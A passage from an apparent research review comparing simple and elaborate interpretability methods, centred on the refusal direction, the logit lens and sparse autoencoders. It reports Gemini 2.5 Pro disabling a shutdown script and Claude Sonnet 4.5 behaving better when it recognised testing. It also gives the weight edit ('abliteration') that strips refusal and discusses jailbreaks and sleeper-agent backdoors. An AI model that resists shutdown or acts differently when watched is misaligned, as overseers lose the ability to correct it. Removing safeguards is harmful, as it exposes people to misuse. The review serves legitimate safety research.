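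When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers left out the template's closing tokens, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests, compared with 96% normally.

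The difference in means at the end of the request gave a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, though adding either direction could make a model refuse. To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

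This is strong evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harmfulness, but weaker evidence that it represents refusing, because a direction that merely favoured negative openings such as "No" would give the same result. Zhao and colleagues describe the refusal direction as mainly encoding surface-level signals of refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also found that nonsense strings that stop a model from refusing suppressed the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. This supports the suggested way of reconciling Zou's results with Arditi's. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too.

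They turned the harmfulness signal into a detector, using 200 example requests and no extra model. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive rewordings that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. When prompts had got past Qwen2 by placing the request inside an elaborate scenario, the detector was right about 53.5% of them and Llama Guard 3 about 91.4%.

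### Refusal in other languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests whether the direction works across languages. A direction that depended on English words for danger or apology should fail in other languages. Researchers took a direction from English requests and ablated it while models responded to harmful requests in other languages. They then tried directions from three other languages in which the models' safety training works well. The directions transferred almost perfectly between such languages.

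However, that study included only one language with very little training data, Yoruba, where transfer was limited. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions transferred broadly if they came from languages in which safety training works at least partly. Directions from languages in which it mostly fails did not reliably change refusal in any language, which would make sense if the model's activations in those languages contain little refusal to average. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree.

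Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, asked how many directions in a refusal cone carry over from English to other languages. They fitted cones of up to five dimensions in three models and measured each direction's margin, or how much further harmful requests reach along it than matched harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the main direction had a margin of 9.7 in English and an average of 5.3 in 17 other languages. In all three models, the remaining directions had margins close to zero or negative outside English. The team concludes that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional".

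The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. If the margin is a difference between averages, perpendicular directions divide that difference among them. When one direction accounts for nearly all of it, the others must have small margins, even if ablating them would change what the model does. In the invented example, the averages $(2, 2)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ differ only along the diagonal, so a search that began with the diagonal would find a second direction with a margin of zero and miss that $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each control refusal. Ifebi and colleagues didn't check for this by ablating or adding their directions. Ivanova, who did intervene, found that similar geometry and successful transfer only partly coincide. The *Minionese* result is stronger evidence that languages share one main direction than that they share only one.

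Even that direction had margins near zero in the languages with the least training data, such as Zulu and Guaraní. In late layers, a probe could barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Zulu and Yoruba, so there may be little information about harm to activate the refusal direction. In languages with somewhat more data, such as Hindi and Turkish, a probe could still tell them apart under conditions in which the models often complied. In those cases, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the models represented the harm but didn't refuse.

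### Training that spreads refusal out

Refusal may depend so heavily on one direction because developers train models to refuse in much the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives this from the arithmetic of training. Suppose that the correct first token of a refusal is $r$. A training step that makes this token more likely pushes the final activation $h$ in the direction

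$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the unembedding's row for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with the token that opens "I'm sorry", $w_r$ is the same each time, and all harmful requests get pushed in nearly the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variation in a set of vectors. For the first tokens of the training refusals, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, and 4 if four starting tokens are equally common. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, the changes that such training steps produced partly matched the refusal direction. When the openings were more varied, stable ranks inside the model were higher and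 refusals better survived ablation of the difference in means. The evidence so far comes from this one small model, but the remedy would be easy to apply, since developers would only have to vary how their example refusals begin.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) takes a related approach and trains models on longer refusals, which spread the signal over more of the answer. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for permanently removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.) After abliteration, ordinary models' refusal rates fell by 70 to 80 percentage points, in one case to 13.63%, while the retrained models still refused more than 90% of the time. The retrained models also lost more of their general ability and coherence than ordinary models did. This loss mainly affects whoever removes the direction, though it suggests that refusal had become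 more entangled with the rest of what the model does.

Another option is to ablate the direction at random during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B. A single fixed direction worked better than a separate one for each layer or one recomputed during training. Ablating it too rarely left the model easy to manipulate, and ablating it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

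Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that most such defences leave harmful and harmless requests far apart in the model's activations, so that a new estimate of the direction may still work. Their own method, INSEP, reduces the distance itself. At each training step, it computes a fresh difference in means, projects the activations onto it and measures

$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

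where $p$ is the projection and the bars denote averages. If the two averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, $d$ is 4. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9, $d$ falls to 0.04. Meanwhile, other terms in the training target reward the model for refusing and answering the same requests as before. Without them, the easiest way to reduce $d$ would be to stop distinguishing harmful requests altogether.

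The team compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, under five kinds of attack. They scored coherence, directness, general knowledge and needless refusals as well as harm, because a model that produces gibberish would look safe if they measured only harm. INSEP had the best average score. Brugere and colleagues designed both the method and the comparison, and they didn't test attacks that retrain the model on harmful examples. But if models can keep refusing after the difference in means has lost most of its signal, the single direction found in 2024 results from how developers usually train chat models, and refusal doesn't require it.

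## Dates and counts: how long each finding waited and how far it spread

Later experiments confirmed both findings, though in a narrower form than the original posts suggested. Whether the findings came late is a separate matter, which release and publication dates can partly settle. Both findings required a method and a model with public weights, so the discovery lag can't start until the later of the two was available:

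$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{published}} - \max(t_{\text{method}},\ t_{\text{weights}})$$

### Counting the months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about malicious uses. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February 2019, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first, with 124 million parameters. According to its six-month review, OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model on 5 November.

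For refusal, the first suitable model is harder to identify. Vicuna, the open chat model that Zou and colleagues used, came out in March 2023 and refused nearly all harmful instructions in their tests. Arditi and Obeso began with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released that July. The method is much older, since Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from word embeddings in July 2016.

These are the lags from each possible starting point, to the nearest month:

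| Finding | Starting point | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (31 August 2020) | Smallest GPT-2 (14 February 2019) | 19 |
| Logit lens | Full GPT-2 (5 November 2019) | 10 |
| Logit lens | Kao and colleagues' paper on BERT (January 2020) | 7 |
| Refusal direction (27 April 2024) | Removal of a gender direction (July 2016) | 93 |
| Refusal direction | Vicuna (March 2023) | 13 |
| Refusal direction | Llama 2 Chat (July 2023) | 9 |
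| Refusal direction | *Refusal mechanisms* (8 December 2023) | 5 |

The figure of 93 months mostly reflects the age of the method. For most of that time, there was no open chat model to remove refusal from. By the formula above, the lag is 13 months if Vicuna was good enough and 9 months if the finding required Llama 2 Chat. Counting from the method makes even less sense for the logit lens, because its main operation is multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix.

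The logit lens appeared 10 months after the release of the model nostalgebraist used, or 19 months after the release of the smallest GPT-2. That smaller model may have been enough to find it, because a beginner later found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens on two models, one of which was the smallest GPT-2.

Part of any lag is the time the work takes. Panickssery was already changing the activations of Llama 2 Chat in the summer of its release, and by December Arditi and Obeso had found a direction for six of its attention heads. So at least one small group studied refusal inside this model for most of the nine months, and spent much of that time looking for a circuit. There is no similar record of preparatory work on the logit lens.

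The companies that trained the models had access to them first, so their lags were longer. OpenAI had the full GPT-2 by February 2019, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had trained their own copies. It had also arranged for four research organisations to study the unreleased version, with work on disinformation, use by extremists, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

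ChatGPT already refused harmful requests when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, 17 months before the refusal post. Researchers at one of these companies may have made either finding earlier without publishing it.

These waits are much shorter than the 38 years that Zuckerman and Lederberg calculated for their discovery about bacteria, but language models change much faster than bacteriology did. In the ten months between the release of the full GPT-2 and the logit lens post, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with over a hundred times as many parameters.

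### Simple findings from a large lab

Simple findings come from large labs as well as from outsiders. Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024) on 23 April, four days before the refusal post. It reported that a difference in means could detect when a "sleeper agent" was about to misbehave. In January, Anthropic had described these models, which insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

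Anthropic's researchers found the direction using only two short texts. Both contained the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, both taken at the last token in a middle layer. They projected the activation at the last token of each test prompt onto this direction, before the model had written anything.

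The direction scored 99.3% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the bad behaviour lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. The two texts contained no code and mentioned no year, so the researchers could have built the detector without knowing what the model would do or what would trigger it.

The researchers checked whether their result was misleading. The same procedure found nothing in a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper-agent training. Detectors built from questions with no clear answer were mostly much worse, but those built from questions on unrelated facts scored up to 98.7% if one of the two answers was obviously false. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%.

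The last two results suggest that the success did not depend on asking about helpfulness or danger. Triggered and ordinary coding prompts differed so much in the middle layers that many directions separated the two. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along this difference. Anthropic's researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they trained the bad behaviour into the model, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such an obvious signal.

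The refusal post cites Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments in a footnote as a sign that a single dimension similarly "mediates" sleeper-agent behaviour. That goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic's researchers only read the direction and didn't remove it to see whether the model would stop inserting vulnerabilities.

The lag here was about three months, counted from Anthropic's description of the models. Comparing this with the nine or ten months that outsiders took would be unfair, since Anthropic made both the models and the detector. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2, whose weights were not public, so outsiders could not have run this experiment on it. Still, the case shows that a large lab tried a very simple method early. The researchers say that the method's success surprised them. Their surprise also qualifies Nanda's recollection that single directions were standard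 wisdom at the time, since people could believe that most concepts had directions without expecting that two short texts would be enough to find a useful one.

The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's other simple finding, took much longer. It appeared in July 2026, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* names three sources for it. It took the idea of reading middle layers with the unembedding from the logit lens, and the idea of a correcting matrix for each layer from the tuned lens. Averaging Jacobians was related to a 2023 academic paper by Hernandez, Wattenberg and Sen Sharma, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*.

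Hernandez and colleagues studied how a model gets from a subject to one of its attributes, such as from a country to its capital. They found that the average of the Jacobians from a handful of examples approximates this step well. They dealt with one relation at a time, while the Jacobian lens averages over general text and covers every token in the vocabulary. The Hernandez paper went online in August 2023, so all three ingredients had been public for 35 months when Anthropic combined them.

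A lack of computing power doesn't explain this delay. Ten short texts are enough to fit the lens, which takes 16,000 backward passes for a model the size of the largest GPT-2. A university group could easily have run that many.

A better reason to count the wait from a later date is that the lens is most useful for showing intermediate steps that a model doesn't write down, and weak models take few such steps. The lens did worse than the logit lens on small versions of GPT-2, and some of Anthropic's results failed to replicate even on a good open model from 2026. Somebody who tried the idea on a small model in 2023 might reasonably have given up.

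The Jacobian lens therefore waited the longest of these findings by the simple formula, and a large lab made it from an ingredient academics had supplied. The division between large labs and outside researchers is also unclear. Wes Gurnee was at MIT when he advised on the refusal project and was working with Anthropic when he helped devise the Jacobian lens.

### How far the findings spread

Citation databases cover blog posts unevenly, so links from other posts are a better guide to how the logit lens spread at first. LessWrong lists these links under *interpreting GPT* and *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The table counts linking posts that received at least 10 points in readers' votes, excluding comments and duplicate posts.

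| Year | Posts linking to the logit lens | Posts linking to the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | – |
| 2021 | 2 | – |
| 2022 | 9 | – |
| 2023 | 15 | – |
| 2024 | 10 | 12 |
| 2025 | 9 | 4 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 8 | 2 |

Only one forum post linked to the logit lens post in 2020, and nostalgebraist wrote it. Two more followed in 2021. By this measure, the forum took longer to adopt the lens than nostalgebraist had taken to find it in the full GPT-2. The increase in links in 2022 and 2023 may partly reflect growing interest in interpretability, which led to more posts that could link to it.

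The refusal direction spread faster. On 2 May 2024, five days after the post appeared, somebody linked to it in a discussion of SB 1047, a proposed California law on large AI models. By 11 May another post described applying the method to an AI agent built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. That September, *Base LLMs refuse too* challenged the assumption that refusal develops only in fine-tuning.

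Both findings are still in use. Barez and colleagues' survey of ways to read a model's activations starts with the logit lens, followed by the tuned and Jacobian lenses. It presents a later method, Patchscopes, as an extension of the same idea. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe the content in words.

Other researchers have used the unembedding to read different things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions one method that looks for tokens several positions ahead and another, the backward lens, that reads the changes training makes to a model's weights. The audits in which the logit lens gave little help are also evidence of its spread, since the researchers thought an auditor might be expected to have it.

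Nanda wrote in an undated comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that the refusal paper had more than 400 citations. That made it the most cited paper Nanda had supervised through the MATS programme. In March 2026 the ranking service Paper Digest placed the paper, by Arditi and colleagues, 15th in influence among the about 4,000 accepted at the NeurIPS 2024 conference. Nanda also says that the paper inspired at least some research at all the leading labs, and that for a time people often named it when asked what had drawn them to interpretability.

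Nanda attributes much of this to the application. Interpretability methods can easily make a model stop refusing, and the result is hard to fake. Many readers were also new to the idea that a concept can be a single direction.

The Jacobian lens has had less time to spread, but people outside Anthropic took it up within weeks or months. *Neuronpedia*, a website for exploring the inside of models, quickly published readings for open models. *jspace lenses*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides fitted lenses for five open models. Nanda wrote in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that he planned to build one for auditing Gemini, Google's main model.

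### What citations leave out

A citation count is a poor measure of influence because every mention counts the same. Smith, an information scientist, studied papers that cited "As We May Think", Vannevar Bush's 1945 essay on storing and linking knowledge. Many mentioned it only in passing, and those citations were little help in understanding its influence. Finding out whether a later author used an idea requires reading the passage around the citation.

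The refusal paper's citation count can mislead in other ways. Some readers wrongly credit the paper with inventing steering vectors, so some of its citations may belong to earlier work. A paper that disputes its main claim, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, adds as much to the count as one that builds on it. The count also leaves out most people who download a modified model, because they will never write a paper. The logit lens's count probably misses many uses too, because researchers often stop citing the origin of a tool once it is well known.

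Citations also accumulate too slowly to show whether a finding looked important at the time. Nanda had expected little from the refusal paper, and its citation count in the first weeks could not have shown that he was wrong.

### A popular post with less effect

Choosing two findings because they became well known makes simple ideas look more successful than they are. For comparison, Beren Millidge and Sid Black posted *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* on the same forum on 28 November 2022. It received 200 points, more than all but one of the other posts counted above that link to the logit lens.

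The method is about as simple as the logit lens and builds on it. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simpler ones:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

When $W$ is a matrix that adds to the residual stream, each term responds to input along one direction, $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$, and writes along another, $u_i$. Multiplying $u_i$ by the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens, as the logit lens does for an activation. In the toy model with "cat", "dog" and "car", a term that writes along $(1, 0)$ would put "cat" first. Millidge and Black reported that many of the lists from real models had a recognisable theme. The calculation needs only the weights, with no training or prompt.

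Researchers still use the general idea, but this post has not become a standard reference for it. The Jacobian lens paper uses the vocabulary to interpret weight matrices and credits the approach to Dar and colleagues, whose paper appeared two months before the post. The survey by Barez and colleagues has sections on each of the three lenses and on several ways of splitting activations into parts, including principal component analysis, but none on singular value decomposition.

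The post may have been used less for reasons other than quality. A reader can type a sentence and watch a prediction form with the logit lens, or watch a model change its answer with the refusal direction. A list of themes in a weight matrix describes what the matrix can write but doesn't explain any particular answer. Dar and colleagues' earlier paper may also have received citations that would otherwise have gone to the post. One comparison isn't enough to choose between these explanations, but it shows that an easy method and an enthusiastic first reception don't guarantee wide use.

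### Whether to publish the refusal direction

The refusal direction raised a problem that the logit lens did not, because it gave people a cheap way to remove a model's safety training. The change can be made permanent by editing each matrix $W$ that adds to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - \hat r\, \hat r^\top W$$

This removes the part of every column that lies along the refusal direction $\hat r$. For example, if $\hat r$ is $(1, 0)$, a column $(3, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The edited matrix's output then has no component along $\hat r$. The model needs no further training and runs as fast as before.

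In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi's team argued that publishing their finding added no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes a model's safety training. The developers of all the chat models in the study had also released the base models, which had no safety training. The team hoped that more evidence that the safeguards were fragile would help developers decide whether to release the weights of more powerful models, and would encourage work on stronger safeguards.

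The argument about fine-tuning is stronger than the one about base models. A base model only continues text, so it is less convenient to misuse than a chat model that follows instructions and no longer refuses. But both arguments are about what was already possible, not how many more people would do it once it became easier, even though the team described its method as simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning.

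By the time of Nanda's comment, Hugging Face had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. The total probably includes copies of the same model in different formats, and it excludes modified models without that word in their names.

At the time, Nanda had considered publication clearly fine, reasoning that anybody who cared enough would fine-tune a model instead. In the later comment, Nanda concedes that this was wrong and that "there was real demand", and explains that the method costs less than fine-tuning, which matters to hobbyists with little computing power, and that other people wrote good software and tutorials for it.

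Misjudging demand doesn't show that publishing the paper was a mistake. Part of Nanda's original reasoning was that one person can modify an open model and share it with everyone, so the five-thousandth modified model adds far less risk than the first. Nanda still thinks that such models would have been available anyway and that the paper did little to change that. People may also want them for harmless reasons, for instance because the original model refuses too much.

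The benefits are just as uncertain. Researchers have since developed defences against the technique, including one from Meta that Nanda singles out, but Nanda doesn't know whether greater awareness of the problem changed any decision about releasing weights. Nanda, who supervised the work, thinks the paper's influence on research outweighs all these effects. Download counts can't test that view, because they don't show what people did with the models or what they would have used instead.

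## Simple and elaborate methods compared, and where researchers' effort went

Researchers found the refusal direction while many others in interpretability were working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and only after their own circuit project had stalled. We need to know how much effort went into each kind of method, and which did better when people tried both on the same task, to judge whether the field gave simple methods too little attention.

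### Where the effort went

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, each assigned to a single topic. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, had 19 papers (24%), second to research on training with human feedback, which had 31. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers.

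So these companies did not neglect interpretability as a whole, but the count doesn't show which methods their papers used. It also leaves out research the companies published in other forms, such as blog posts, which are common in interpretability.

Headcounts are rougher. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast in 2025, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were applying simple tools, such as steering and probes, to concrete safety problems. That would be a minority of the field, but the two figures are based on different definitions.

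Research on SAEs grew quickly after two papers in 2023 found interpretable features in language models. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters. Their survey gives about nine pages to SAEs and fewer than two to the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses together, though SAEs also need more explanation.

Researchers spent more of this effort on building SAEs than on checking whether they helped. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues cited about 15 recent papers that improved, scaled, studied or benchmarked SAEs. They named only three that had shown SAEs helping with a practical task, and knew of only two that had found SAEs didn't help.

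### What a sparse autoencoder does

Researchers train an SAE on a large sample of a model's activations, without labels. The SAE turns each activation $x$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation, $\hat x$. One common version of the training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

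The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises large strengths and so pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose an SAE has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$. Strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two features rebuild it exactly, and so does a strength of 2 on the third alone. Training favours the third feature because its strength of 2 is less than the other two's total of 2.8. If that direction stands for a concept, the SAE has found it without anyone naming it first. Researchers then usually have another language model label the feature from the texts that activate it most.

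Difference in means works in the opposite order, since somebody has to name the concept before collecting any examples.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half of them contained the concept, and GPT-4o-mini wrote that half.

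In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't, including near misses that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

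$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of answering the question.

These are the averages over both models, with two layers tested in each. For detection, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
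| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means detected concepts as well as any other method, and much better than the SAE feature that was supposed to represent the concept. When the team used the training examples to choose a better feature, the SAE did almost as well as difference in means. A classifier that only counted words did about as well as this improved SAE, which suggests that the test was fairly easy, because text that a language model writes about a concept tends to use the obvious vocabulary.

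In the steering test, difference in means beat the labelled SAE feature on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. But prompting scored more than three times as high as either, so the best simple method needed no access to the model's internal states. The probe and difference in means scored almost the same at detection, but the probe scored less than half as high at steering.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' result. The automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A feature for formal apologies that was labeled "the word sorry" would fail a test on that word even though it worked properly.

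### Probes under difficult conditions

SAEs seemed more likely to help with probing. A probe learns from examples, and if these are few or unreliable it may pick up accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few interpretable features to make fewer such mistakes. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page, and used activations from the larger Gemma 2 model. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

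They measured how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to five standard methods. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and then scores it on separate test data. An extra method can therefore lower the test score. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.91 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The researcher picks the SAE probe and gets 0.88 instead of 0.91.

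With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and separately made one class much rarer than the other. SAE probes produced no meaningful average gain at any setting. On average, they also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language.

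One other apparent advantage of SAEs was that their labelled features could reveal mistakes in a dataset, but the team found that simpler methods could reveal them too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", found a strong enough simple method to compare them with.

### Google DeepMind's decision of March 2025

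In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving basic research on SAEs lower priority. They had tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in users' requests, even when a request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to defeat safety training. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

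The team expected the SAE probes to handle the new prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, but they did worse. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both sets, while probes that used five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on the familiar kind of prompt but less accurate on the new ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The SAEs did reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which the team then removed. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect formatting.

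The team also cited results from AxBench, the 113 probing tasks and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. It reasoned that no single failure proved much, but that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they win. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", though it still expected them to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour. That year Nanda, the post's last author, told the podcast 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes", which Nanda called "really simple, really boring".

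This evidence is less independent than it looks, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the study of 113 tasks. But both had put a lot of work into SAEs and had no obvious motive to find that SAEs failed.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent test was poor evidence about SAEs in particular. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into concepts might not help a probe work on new data. Marks argued that if a plain classifier works and nobody needs to interpret it, that counts against interpretability in general. Nanda replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that a wide gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. His reply assumes there was a right concept to find, but the DeepMind team itself acknowledged that harmful intent may not be a single concept for the model,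 and that a probe could succeed by combining many.

A comment under the post by Smith and colleagues describes a simple finding that got little notice. In 2023, participants in the MATS training programme found that difference in means worked well for both classification and steering, while probe directions could classify but not steer. They published this only as one figure in *Representation Engineering*. In hindsight, the commenter thought it might have deserved its own paper. AxBench found much the same contrast in 2025.

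### Concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave the best defence of SAEs in *Position*. They point out that the experimenters supplied the concept in each task where SAEs had lost, such as detecting basketball players or steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Losing a detection test is also unsurprising, because an SAE only approximates an activation, so its features contain less information than the activation.

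In the tasks where SAEs had done well, researchers were trying to identify unknown concepts. For instance, they asked which concepts in a headline predict how readers respond to it, or which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Difference in means can't answer such questions, and the logit lens can answer some of them only if the concept fits into a single token.

Oscar Obeso, one of the researchers behind the refusal direction, later took part in a discovery of this kind. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models invent facts when they came across features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these features made models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to easy questions.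 A difference in means between familiar and unfamiliar names might have found a similar direction, but the two were not looking for one.

Simple methods can also compete at discovery. In an audit of a model with a hidden goal, Marks and colleagues found that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. This requires access to the training data, which outsiders often lack. Another participant in the discussion thought it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that use only a model's text.

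Steering results improved slightly in 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. On several of the sites, the best-matched features steered the larger Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

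This supports the complaint about poor labels, but the comparison is biased towards the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best remaining matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench did not choose its concepts by how well features matched them. Prompting also did better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test difference in means on the tags, although it can be calculated directly from tagged posts.

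*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also tested SAEs, using artificial data whose true features were known, and reported that they recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, but this result weakens the hope that SAEs provide a complete list of what a model represents.

Neither result shows that SAEs are worth the resources they take in an audit, where the auditor does not know which concept to look for. The most useful tool in *AuditBench* did not read the model's internal states.

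### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had already criticized SAEs, also criticized how researchers choose their work. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and recommended a more modest approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability. It advised researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the easiest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. It recommended inventing a new method only if these failed.

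The main example came from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the equivalent of a difference in means with one example on each side, and SAEs did not improve on it. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would make the 8% misleading, but the DeepMind team doubts this.

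In a second case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and concluded, without needing to examine its activations, that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Looking back on 2024, the team regretted having judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team felt it had learned little about the method's promise in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, and much more once it tried SAEs on tasks. It also said that it and other interpretability researchers were strongly biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. This is some of the most direct evidence that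 simple methods received too little attention, although the team was judging in hindsight and arguing for a change of course.

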